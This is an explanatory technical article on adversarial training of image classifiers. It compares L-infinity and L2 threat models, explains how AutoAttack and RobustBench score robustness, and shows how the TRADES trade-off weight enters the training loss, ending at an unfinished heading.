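# How adversarial training results depend on the trade-off weight and on the threat model (L-infinity and L2)

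## What adversarial training does and how its results are scored

Adversarial training trains a classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not alter its answer. Most of the research concerns images. An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, one for the intensity of each colour at each pixel. It returns a score for every class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. An ordinarily trained classifier can be very accurate and still have almost no resistance to an attacker. One such network on the public leaderboard RobustBench classifies 94.78% of its test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0.0% when an attacker may shift each number by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a change that a person would hardly notice.

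Most results in this field come from three public image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, including 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, which are larger than CIFAR's, in 1,000 classes.

### Adversarial examples and the two norms

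*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the definition of an adversarial example that most papers share. For an image x that the classifier assigns to its correct class c, an image z is an adversarial example if it lies within a chosen distance epsilon of x, all its pixel values are valid, and the classifier gives its highest score to a class other than c. The threat model consists of the limit epsilon and the way distance is measured. Together they define a region around x, called a ball whatever its shape, and the attacker may pick any point in it.

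The two most common measures of how far an attacker has changed an image are the L-infinity and L2 norms. For example, if an attacker changes an "image" of three numbers, each on a scale from 0 to 1, from (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to (0.52, 0.17, 0.86), the change is (0.02, −0.03, 0.06). Its L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, 0.06. Its L2 norm is its ordinary length as a vector, √(0.0004 + 0.0009 + 0.0036) = 0.07.

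The two measures can rank the same changes differently by size. A change of (0.06, 0.06, 0.06) has an L-infinity norm of 0.06 and an L2 norm of about 0.104, while a change of (0.07, 0, 0) has a norm of 0.07 under both. An L-infinity limit of 0.06 therefore permits the first change and forbids the second, while an L2 limit of 0.07 permits the second and forbids the first. In three dimensions the L-infinity ball is a cube and the L2 ball is a sphere, and with these limits neither contains the other.

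The limit on how much an attacker may change an image has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 0.7. An attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell what the picture showed. The usual test limits on CIFAR-10, 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, are far too small to allow this.

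### The min-max objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. The loss L is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the largest loss that the attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

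Here S is the set of allowed changes and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. An advantage of this formula is that it defines a set of changes to resist instead of a particular attack. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no change in S can cause a high loss on it. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). Training on the output of PGD is called PGD-AT.

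For each image in a training batch, the procedure picks a random starting point inside the ball around that image. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction that raises the loss fastest, and moves the point a short way in that direction.

The direction of PGD's uphill step depends on the norm. Suppose the gradient for the three-number image is (0.2, −0.3, 0.6), which has length 0.7. Under L-infinity, PGD keeps only the signs, (1, −1, 1), and multiplies them by the step size, so a step of 0.06 is (0.06, −0.06, 0.06). Even the numbers that have little effect on the loss move by the full amount, because L-infinity measures only the largest change and moving the others just as far doesn't make the step any larger. Under L2, PGD divides the gradient by its length and multiplies by the step size, so a step of 0.07 is (0.02, −0.03, 0.06),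 with most of the change in the number that affects the loss most.

After a few steps, the change may exceed the limit, and projection brings it back to the nearest allowed point. Suppose the change is (0.04, −0.06, 0.12). For an L-infinity limit of 0.06, projection caps the size of each entry at 0.06, which gives (0.04, −0.06, 0.06). For an L2 limit of 0.07, it halves the whole change, whose length is 0.14, to (0.02, −0.03, 0.06). Implementations also clip the pixel values to their valid range. Then the gradient, step and projection repeat.

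The training procedure changes the network only after the attack has finished. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, at the attacked images, and updates the parameters as in ordinary training. It is not obvious that this update lowers the worst-case loss, because the worst-case change δ shifts whenever the parameters do. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation: for a smooth function, the gradient taken at the inner maximum is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply, because real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The support is instead empirical, as the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in their runs.

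For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with an L-infinity radius of 8 on the 0–255 scale and seven attack steps of size 2. With the parameter update, this takes roughly eight forward and backward passes through the network, where ordinary training takes one. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs less computation because it takes a single full-size step, but when they trained with it at a large radius, the network learned to handle only the narrow set of changes FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Some small networks that could learn the task with ordinary training gave the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

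### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the attack behind them

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every change within the test budget. The budget includes leaving the image unchanged, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy is also much harder to measure. One successful change shows that an image is not safe, but an attack may fail only because it was poor. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that computing exact robust accuracy for balls of this kind is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice rules it out for networks of any useful size. Papers therefore report the share of images still classified correctly under a particular attack. This share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack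 can only lower it.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how much measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. Their wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD-AT. At a test budget of 8, the same adversarially trained network kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for individual images, that no allowed change can cause a misclassification. This bound is often very loose unless the network was trained with certification in mind. RobustBench lists one such network on CIFAR-10, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. Its clean accuracy is 44.73%, about half that of the networks listed around it. This low clean accuracy is a large part of why the field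 mostly works with attacks, which give upper bounds.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If each research group chooses and tunes its own attack, their upper bounds are not comparable, and a group that tunes carelessly gets a flattering score. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take that choice away. It is a fixed set of four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
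- APGD-T uses the same search on another loss, the difference of logits ratio, which compares the network's raw class scores in a way that does not depend on their overall scale. It tries to push each image towards nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, where the PGD attacks look for the highest loss inside the ball. It also works through nine target classes.
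- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help.

An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four of AutoAttack's attacks. Using different attacks matters because they fail on different networks. One CIFAR-10 defence in Croce and Hein's tests had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under APGD-T. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 published networks without random components, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell comparatively little, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

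AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool, but papers do not always run it in full. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses three attacks on a quarter of the test images, and it estimates that its scores are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Many neighbouring leaderboard entries differ by less than that.

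Each adversarial-attack track on the RobustBench leaderboard uses one fixed dataset, norm and budget, and gives the attacker full knowledge of the network. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on contributors' scores. They exclude networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem every time they classify an image, because such networks tend to defeat standard attacks without being more robust. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust models in four RobustBench tracks, the newest from 2024.

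The ranking uses the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated for each network, whether with AutoAttack or another attack. On the main CIFAR-10 track (L-infinity, 8/255), the top network has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. A similar network with an added operation called MeanSparse has a higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but ranks second because an attack adapted to that operation lowered it to 73.10%.

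### Two choices behind a single score

RobustBench fixes the attack and the test budget, but not how contributors train their networks. Many training methods since PGD-AT have a trade-off weight, a constant in the loss that sets how much robustness counts against accuracy on unmodified images. The best-known example is TRADES, published in 2019. On the main CIFAR-10 track, the TRADES network has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for PGD-AT on the same architecture. Its robust accuracy is about nine points higher and its clean accuracy about two points lower. These figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the weight its developers chose. The leaderboard has columns for architecture, extra data and place of publication, but none for the trade-off weight or the training radius. A note on the TRADES entry says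 that it uses a budget of 0.031, slightly less than 8/255.

Robust accuracy also depends on the threat model, which the score alone does not show. By Bunzel's count, the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the L-infinity track average 53.44% robust accuracy, and the 20 on the L2 track average 76.36%. The higher L2 average does not mean those models are better defended, because they faced a different test, which Bunzel considers weaker. The budget matters just as much within one norm. Mądry and colleagues attacked their networks at a range of L-infinity budgets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training radius, which a score at the training radius alone would not have shown.

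Bunzel chooses not to combine clean and robust accuracy into one figure, arguing that doing so loses information. Reporting both is better, but the two figures still describe only one network, trained at one trade-off weight and attacked under one norm at one budget. At another weight, the same method might have had two points less clean accuracy and more robustness, or the reverse, and a competing method that looks worse at the weight chosen for it might have done better at a different one.

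## How L-infinity and L2 budgets differ and how to set them

Papers on CIFAR-10 usually test at 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2, and papers on ImageNet at 4/255 in L-infinity or 3.0 in L2. All four budgets are for pixel values between 0 and 1. At these budgets the two norms permit quite different attacks, and a larger number does not always mean a stronger attack.

### Where the standard budgets came from

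The standard budgets are conventions. Mądry and colleagues, who used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, wanted the allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity. They chose the L-infinity ball because earlier work had studied it, and left better measures of similarity to future research. Croce and colleagues took the RobustBench budgets from the literature and used the same L-infinity and L2 budgets for CIFAR-100 as for CIFAR-10. They did not set up an L2 track for ImageNet, so the L2 budget of 3.0 is a custom among papers rather than a leaderboard rule.

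Croce and colleagues justify these limits by requiring that the true label stay the same throughout the ball, and they call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient. A budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the pixel range, and a classifier that fails under so small a change is hard to trust. Robustness within this budget does not guarantee that a classifier will handle rotated images or shifted colours.

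### What each ball contains

A CIFAR-10 image has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, an attacker may change every value by 8/255 at once. The L2 length of that change is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is about three and a half times the L2 budget of 0.5.

An attacker with the L2 budget who spreads the change evenly can move each value by only 0.5/√3072, about 2.3/255. But the same attacker could change a single value by 127/255, half of its range. As in the three-number example, neither ball contains the other.

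Almost all of the volume of the 8/255 L-infinity ball lies outside the L2 ball, because a point picked uniformly at random from the L-infinity ball has an L2 length very close to 1.0, twice the L2 budget. Changes that only the L2 budget permits move at least one value by more than 8/255.

ImageNet networks commonly take images of 224 × 224 pixels, which gives d = 150,528 and √d of about 388. Changing every value by 4/255 moves the image 6.09 in L2, about twice the L2 budget of 3.0. An attacker can use that budget of 3.0 to change every value by about 2.0/255, or to change only nine values across their whole range, which can turn three pixels from black to white.

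| Budget | Largest change to one value | Change per value if spread evenly | Largest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 127/255 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 4/255 | 4/255 | 6.09 |
| ImageNet, L2 3.0 | 255/255 | 2.0/255 | 3.0 |

Comparing budgets by their numerical size is therefore a mistake. The ImageNet L2 budget is six times the CIFAR-10 one, yet an attacker who spreads it evenly can change each input value by less. The CIFAR-10 L2 budget of 0.5 is about 16 times the L-infinity budget of 8/255, but the largest change it permits, measured in L2 norm, is less than a third of the largest change permitted by the L-infinity budget.

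The same L2 budget also allows a smaller change per value in a larger image, if the change is spread evenly. A budget of 3.0 comes to 2.0/255 per value at 224 × 224 pixels and 1.15/255 at 384 × 384. An L-infinity budget limits each value separately, so Croce and colleagues apply 4/255 to all ImageNet networks, whatever image size they take.

### How much each budget can raise the loss

The network determines whether an attacker benefits more from many small changes or a few large ones. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. A small change δ raises the loss by about the sum of gᵢδᵢ, and the attacker tries to maximize that sum within the budget.

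Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the best choice is the same as in a PGD step: every value moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry. Each product is then ε|gᵢ|, and the total is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is its L1 norm:

rise in loss under L-infinity ≈ ε‖g‖₁

Under an L2 limit, the entries share one budget. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the sum of products cannot exceed the length of g times the length of δ, and that it reaches this value when δ points the same way as g. The total is therefore:

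rise in loss under L2 ≈ ε‖g‖₂

The gradient (0.2, −0.3, 0.6) has an L1 norm of 1.1 and an L2 norm of 0.7, so an L-infinity attack of size 0.06 raises the loss by about 0.066, and an L2 attack of size 0.07 raises it by about 0.049.

L1 is the dual norm of L-infinity, and L2 is its own dual. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proved the general version of this result. The formula is exact only for infinitely small changes, but in the paper's experiments the first-order term also dominated at realistic attack sizes. The paper also showed that, when the radius ε is small, training on a loss that averages clean and attacked images amounts to ordinary training plus a gradient penalty with weight ε/2. The penalty is on the gradient's L1 norm for L-infinity attacks and on its L2 norm for L2 attacks. The choice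 of norm therefore affects which networks the training favours, and the radius affects how strongly it favours them.

The two formulas show when the standard CIFAR-10 budgets, 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2, are equally harmful. Suppose the gradient has k entries of equal size a and the rest are zero. Its L1 norm is ka and its L2 norm is √k·a. Setting (8/255)·ka equal to 0.5·√k·a gives √k = 15.94, so k is about 254, or 8% of the image's 3,072 values. The L-infinity attack does more damage if the gradient has more nonzero entries than that, and the L2 attack does more if it has fewer.

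When all 3,072 gradient entries are equal, the L-infinity attack raises the loss 3.5 times as much as the L2 attack, but when only one entry is non-zero, the L2 attack raises it 16 times as much as the L-infinity attack. For ImageNet, the break-even point is about 36,600 values, or 24% of the total.

The entries of a real gradient vary in size, so the ratio (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)² serves as an effective count of them, which anyone can compute for a trained network. If the entries followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the effective count for a CIFAR-10 image would be about 1,960, and the L-infinity budget would do nearly three times the damage of the L2 budget. This helps explain the higher average score on RobustBench's L2 track.

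### A linear example in which the ranking changes

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Its margin on an image is how far the total lies on the correct side of zero. The gradient is the same for every input, so the first-order formula is exact, and the strongest attack within a budget of ε reduces the margin by ε times the dual norm of the weights.

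Suppose two such classifiers, A and B, take inputs of 100 values. Classifier A has 100 weights of 0.1 and a margin of 2.0 on a certain image. Classifier B has one weight of 1, 99 weights of 0 and a margin of 1.0. Both weight vectors have an L2 norm of 1, but the L1 norm is 10 for A and 1 for B.

| | Margin without attack | Margin under L2 0.5 | Margin under L-infinity 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
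| Classifier B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

A is safer under the L2 attack and B is safer under the L-infinity attack. At larger budgets, only B misclassifies the image under the L2 attack (budget 1.5), and only A misclassifies it under the L-infinity attack (budget 0.25).

The ranking of A and B depends on the budget as well as the norm. Under L2, both margins shrink at the same rate, so A stays ahead by 1.0 at every budget. Under L-infinity, A's margin shrinks ten times as fast as B's, and B overtakes it at a budget of 1/9, about 0.11. An experimenter whose only L-infinity test used a budget of 0.05 would rank A first under both norms and miss the reversal. Trained networks can also rank differently under different norms, so a ranking should be reported with its norm and budget.

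### What conversion by the square root of d guarantees

For any change δ to an input of d values, two inequalities hold:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞

A classifier that resists every L2 change up to r also resists every L-infinity change up to r/√d, where d is the number of input dimensions, because the L2 norm of such a change is at most r. Resistance to every L-infinity change up to ε guarantees resistance to L2 changes only up to ε.

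On CIFAR-10 these guarantees are weak. A network that resists every L2 perturbation up to 0.5 is guaranteed to resist L-infinity perturbations only up to 2.3/255, a little over a quarter of the standard 8/255 budget. Full resistance at L-infinity 8/255 guarantees resistance only up to L2 0.031, a sixteenth of the standard 0.5 budget. For every network, an L2 budget below 0.031 is an easier test than L-infinity 8/255, and one above 1.74 is a harder test. For L2 budgets between those two values, including 0.5, which test is harder depends on the network.

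The linear example shows how loose the conversion can be. Classifier A first fails at an L2 change of 2.0. Dividing by √100 = 10 gives an L-infinity guarantee of 0.2, which is exactly where A fails. Classifier B first fails at an L2 change of 1.0, so the conversion guarantees only 0.1, although B withstands L-infinity changes up to 1.0. The conversion is exact when the gradient's entries are all equal in size, and too pessimistic by a factor of √d when only one entry is nonzero.

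Some methods have nothing better than this conversion. Random smoothing is a way of giving a classifier a provable L2 radius. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. A short shift of the image hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so if one class leads by enough, no change below a certain length can overturn it. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, that length is

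r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the leading class and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice p₁ is a lower bound and p₂ an upper bound.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, used this method to certify L-infinity robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained at an L2 radius of 0.435, which they divided by √3072 to get an L-infinity radius of 2/255. With σ = 0.12, the formula gives that L2 radius only if about 99.99% of the noisy copies receive the same answer. Their network's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 62.6%, the best in their comparison, and its clean accuracy was 78.8%. A certificate at 8/255 would need an L2 radius of 1.74.

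Blum and colleagues proved that using a different kind of noise cannot help much. If the noise is to guarantee L-infinity robustness for every possible base classifier, its variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the pixel values. Dividing an L2 radius by √d therefore gives close to the best L-infinity radius that smoothing can guarantee. Blum and colleagues had to double σ to 0.24 to get similar accuracy curves for CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 64 × 64. Continuing that pattern to 224 × 224 gives a σ of 0.84, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and noise of that size would hide most of the picture. This limit applies to smoothing, not to networks in general. A network like classifier B can resist much larger L-infinity changes than the conversion indicates, but a certificate that must hold for every base classifier cannot reflect that extra robustness.

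People also use √d to choose budgets of comparable size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest an L2 budget of √d times the L-infinity budget, so that the typical change per pixel value stays the same. They show that this also preserves the average signal-to-noise ratio across norms and image sizes, and they think it could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception. Their rule would pair an L-infinity budget of 8/255 with an L2 budget of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 with 6.09 on ImageNet. The standard L2 budgets are 3.5 times and 2 times smaller than these, so by this rule the usual L2 tests are easier than the L-infinity tests. This convention does not make the scores comparable, because an L2 ball of this size contains the whole L-infinity ball and is therefore at least as hard for every network.

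### Visible change and changed labels

Neither norm measures visibility well. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested whether people judge changes by a pixel norm. If they did, every change would become just noticeable at the same value of that norm, whatever its direction. In an experiment with 42 participants, the values differed greatly between directions. The paper rejected the hypothesis that people judge changes by the L1, L2 or L-infinity norm, with a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for each.

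Large changes can also be hard to notice. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes attacks that alter an image's colours or texture, often by 0.2 to 0.3 in L-infinity, which is six to ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. The study measured how often people preferred the attacked image, where 50% is ideal for an attacker. For ordinary iterative attacks, the rate fell from 49.7% to 33.2% when the average size of the change rose to about 0.34. The comparable falls for the colour and texture attacks were 4 and 3 percentage points, and neither was statistically significant.

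These results limit what a robustness score covers. A more serious objection is that the score itself may be wrong, because the ball may contain images whose true class has changed. Scoring treats the original label as correct everywhere in the ball. If an attacker turns a 3 into something that people read as an 8, a classifier that answers "8" counts as fooled and one that still answers "3" counts as robust.

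In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) took a network for handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity budget of 0.4. They looked for changes within that budget that altered the digit for human readers but left the network's answer the same. The network agreed with people on 63% of the examples from an automated procedure and on 12% of those made by hand, and 12% is about chance for ten classes. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the wrong answer on the images where they disagreed. Training for more robustness to norm-bounded perturbations made this problem worse, because it made networks less sensitive to changes that alter the digit.

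The true labels of MNIST digits are easy to change within the usual budget because the digits are nearly black and white and the budget is very large. Tramèr and colleagues' examples for natural images are well above the standard budgets. They cite changed labels at 25/255 and 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 16/255 on ImageNet, and they replaced whole objects in ImageNet pictures at L2 distances of 19 and 22. These examples did not rule out that 8/255 was safe.

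Newer evidence makes this doubtful for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 test images that a leading network got wrong under attack, which matches the 26.29% error of the top RobustBench entry at 8/255. The study classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid, based on answers from people and GPT-4. The attack had added a recognisable object of another class to some of these images and made the original object unrecognisable in others. People's accuracy was 25% lower on average on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and every participant's accuracy fell by at least 21%.

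Leaving the 727 invalid images out of the test would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to about 79.5%. This correction is rough because the study examined only images on which one network failed, and attacks on another network would produce different images. Still, the difference of about 5.8 points is larger than the gaps between many neighbouring leaderboard entries. The study also puts average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the limit its extrapolation predicts for ever larger training runs. A robust accuracy of 100% at 8/255 is probably not a sensible target on CIFAR-10, and a budget much above 8/255 would be hard to defend.

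### Setting and stating a budget

1. Start from what the attacker can do. Croce and colleagues consider norm limits realistic where someone can submit an image directly in digital form, and much less so for attacks in the physical world. L-infinity suits cases in which no single value may change much. L2 suits cases in which a few values may change a lot as long as the total stays small.

2. Use the standard budget for the dataset if the results will stand beside published ones, and report any other budget in addition to it. For L2 on images of an unusual size, scale the budget with √d. For example, 0.5 at 32 × 32 corresponds to 1.0 at 64 × 64.

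3. Check the labels. Attack a robust network at the planned budget and ask people to classify the results without seeing the original labels. Have them classify the clean images too, because people also make mistakes on small pictures. If many of the attacked images have changed class, lower the budget.

4. Apply the limit to the pixel values and not to whatever the network receives after preprocessing. Many networks subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, therefore divide both the budget and the step size by the same standard deviation. If it is 0.25, a limit of 8/255 becomes 32/255 after normalisation. An experimenter who forgets this and applies 8/255 to the normalised values is really testing at 2/255, and the network will look far more robust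 than it is. For L2, a single rescaled number is not enough when the channels have different standard deviations, because the ball becomes an ellipsoid. It is safer to make the normalisation the first layer of the network and run the attack on the original pixel values.

5. Write the exact number. The budget of 0.031 in the TRADES entry on RobustBench is 7.9/255, because 8/255 is 0.03137. That network loses about 32 percentage points under attack, roughly four points for each step of 1/255. At that average rate, the rounding is worth about 0.4 points, enough to reorder close entries. If the attacked image has to be saved with whole-number pixel values, 0.031 permits changes of only 7 steps where 8/255 permits 8.

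6. State the norm, the number, the pixel scale and the image size together, and give the training radius separately from the test budget. A complete statement would be: "L-infinity, 8/255 for training and testing, on 32 × 32 × 3 images with values in [0, 1], applied before normalisation, with attacked values clipped to [0, 1]."

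## How the trade-off weight enters the training loss

The norm and budget do not specify how much clean accuracy a developer should give up for robustness. In TRADES, the developer sets this with the trade-off weight. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived the loss by splitting robust error into two parts, bounding both with quantities that a network can minimise, and extending the result to many classes. The loss has two terms because of this split, but the derivation does not determine their relative weight.

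### Natural error and boundary error

Robust error is one minus robust accuracy, and an input can add to it in two ways. Natural error covers the inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Boundary error covers the inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. No input belongs to both groups, so the two errors add up:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

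The TRADES network on RobustBench has a natural error of 15.08% and a boundary error of 31.84%. The PGD-AT network with the same architecture has a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of 43.10%. TRADES has the lower robust error because its boundary error is about 11 points lower, while its natural error is only about 2 points higher.

Zhang and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that reducing one of the two errors can increase the other. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between negative and positive. With ε = 0.1 there are ten stripes. One classifier matches the label of every stripe, and the other labels every input positive.

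| | Follows the stripes | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

The first classifier labels every unmodified input correctly, but every input is within ε of a border between stripes, so an attacker can always change its answer. The second is wrong on half of the inputs, and an attacker cannot increase that error because the classifier has no decision boundary to cross.

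Robust error counts both kinds of mistake equally, so the constant classifier scores better. Someone who cares more about unmodified inputs could multiply the boundary error by a weight w. The striped classifier then scores w and the constant one scores 1/2, so the striped classifier is better when w is below 1/2. The trade-off weight in TRADES is meant to serve the same purpose as w.

### The surrogate bound and what it says about lambda

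Training can't minimise error counts directly by following the gradient, because a tiny change in the network's parameters usually leaves the counts unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. It therefore uses a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Zhang and colleagues begin with two classes, labelled y = −1 and y = +1. The network returns one score f(x), whose sign is the predicted class, so f(x)·y is positive when the prediction is right. The surrogate φ turns this product into a penalty. One choice is the logistic loss φ(a) = log₂(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which equals 1 at a = 0, rises as a becomes more negative and approaches 0 as a grows. The theory requires φ to be classification-calibrated, which means roughly that minimising the surrogate loss leads to the best possible decisions.

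Their Theorem 3.1 compares a classifier's robust error with the lowest natural error that any classifier could reach. The gap between them is at most the sum of two quantities. The first depends on how far the classifier's surrogate loss on clean inputs lies above its minimum. The second is the average of the largest penalty that an attacker can cause by making the attacked score disagree with the clean score. In symbols:

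R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E[ max over x′ of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ]

Here R_φ is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs, a star marks the lowest possible value, and x′ ranges over the ball around x. The function ψ depends only on φ and converts excess surrogate loss into excess error. For the hinge loss, max(1 − a, 0), ψ is the identity function.

The proof splits robust error into natural error plus boundary error. A known result for calibrated losses bounds the excess natural error by the first quantity. Boundary error is at most the probability that some x′ in the ball has a score of the opposite sign to f(x), which makes f(x)f(x′) negative. Dividing by a positive λ keeps this product negative, and φ is at least 1 for negative inputs, so the penalty is at least as large as the boundary error.

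The step that introduces λ therefore works for any positive value. The theorem supports using a loss with one term for clean accuracy and one for agreement between clean and attacked predictions, but it doesn't specify λ. Finding the λ that gives the tightest bound for a given classifier would not determine how much clean accuracy to give up, because the theorem bounds robust error as a whole.

A second theorem shows that no better bound of this kind can hold for all data. Its proof constructs a distribution on two points where the bound is almost exact, so it offers little guidance for experiments on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on an easy task with real data, distinguishing handwritten 1s from 3s at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Across four values of λ from 2 to 5, the two sides of the bound differed by 0.0059 to 0.0068 with no steady trend, so the check gave no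 reason to prefer one value.

Zhang and colleagues leave ψ⁻¹ out of the training loss for simplicity. They rely on λ, a constant tuned by experiment, to approximately reflect the effect of ψ⁻¹, the balance between the two errors, and the looseness of the surrogate.

### The loss for many classes

With more than two classes, the network returns a probability for each one. Let p be its probabilities for the clean image and q those for the attacked image. The TRADES loss, as most later papers write it, is

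clean cross-entropy + β · max over x′ of KL(p ‖ q)

where β = 1/λ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over classes of pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ). It is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. The original paper writes the second term as a cross-entropy between the two predictions, which equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of p. The choice makes no difference to the attack, which holds p fixed, but the entropy would also reward the network for being confident on clean images.

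In the theorem, λ divides the product of scores inside φ, but in this loss it divides the whole second term. If the clean and attacked scores agree and their product is 1, the logistic penalty is 0.45 in both versions at λ = 1. At λ = 1/6, the theorem's version falls to 0.004, while the loss multiplies the penalty by 6, raising it to 2.71. So for an input that is already safe, lowering λ shrinks the penalty in the theorem and increases it in the loss. Zhang and colleagues describe the extension to many classes as a heuristic, and their theorem does not cover the multiplier that experimenters tune.

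A TRADES training step begins with an attack that ignores the label and searches for the x′ whose prediction differs most from the clean one. The divergence between the two predictions is at its minimum at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero, and the attack therefore starts by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues then took ten PGD steps of size 0.007 within an L-infinity radius of 0.031. After the attack, the training step updates the parameters using both terms of the loss.

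Beta directly affects only the parameter update, not the attack, because multiplying the divergence by a positive constant does not change which x′ maximises it. The second term needs no labels, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled images.

### Lambda, 1/lambda and beta

Zhang and colleagues use λ in their formulas, where a smaller value puts more emphasis on robustness, and list 1/λ in their tables. In their released code, Zhang, Yu and colleagues call this multiplier beta (β), suggest values from 1 to 10, and note that larger values make models more robust but less accurate. The RobustBench network has 1/λ = 6, equivalent to β = 6 or λ ≈ 0.167.

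Some later papers use λ for the multiplier itself. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020) compared its method with TRADES at "λ = 4", which is β = 4. Anyone who read that λ in the original sense would train at β = 0.25, a sixteenth of the intended weight. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses 1/λ in the formula and β in the text. It is safest to check the formula, where a constant that multiplies the divergence is β, whatever letter the paper uses.

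### The two limits

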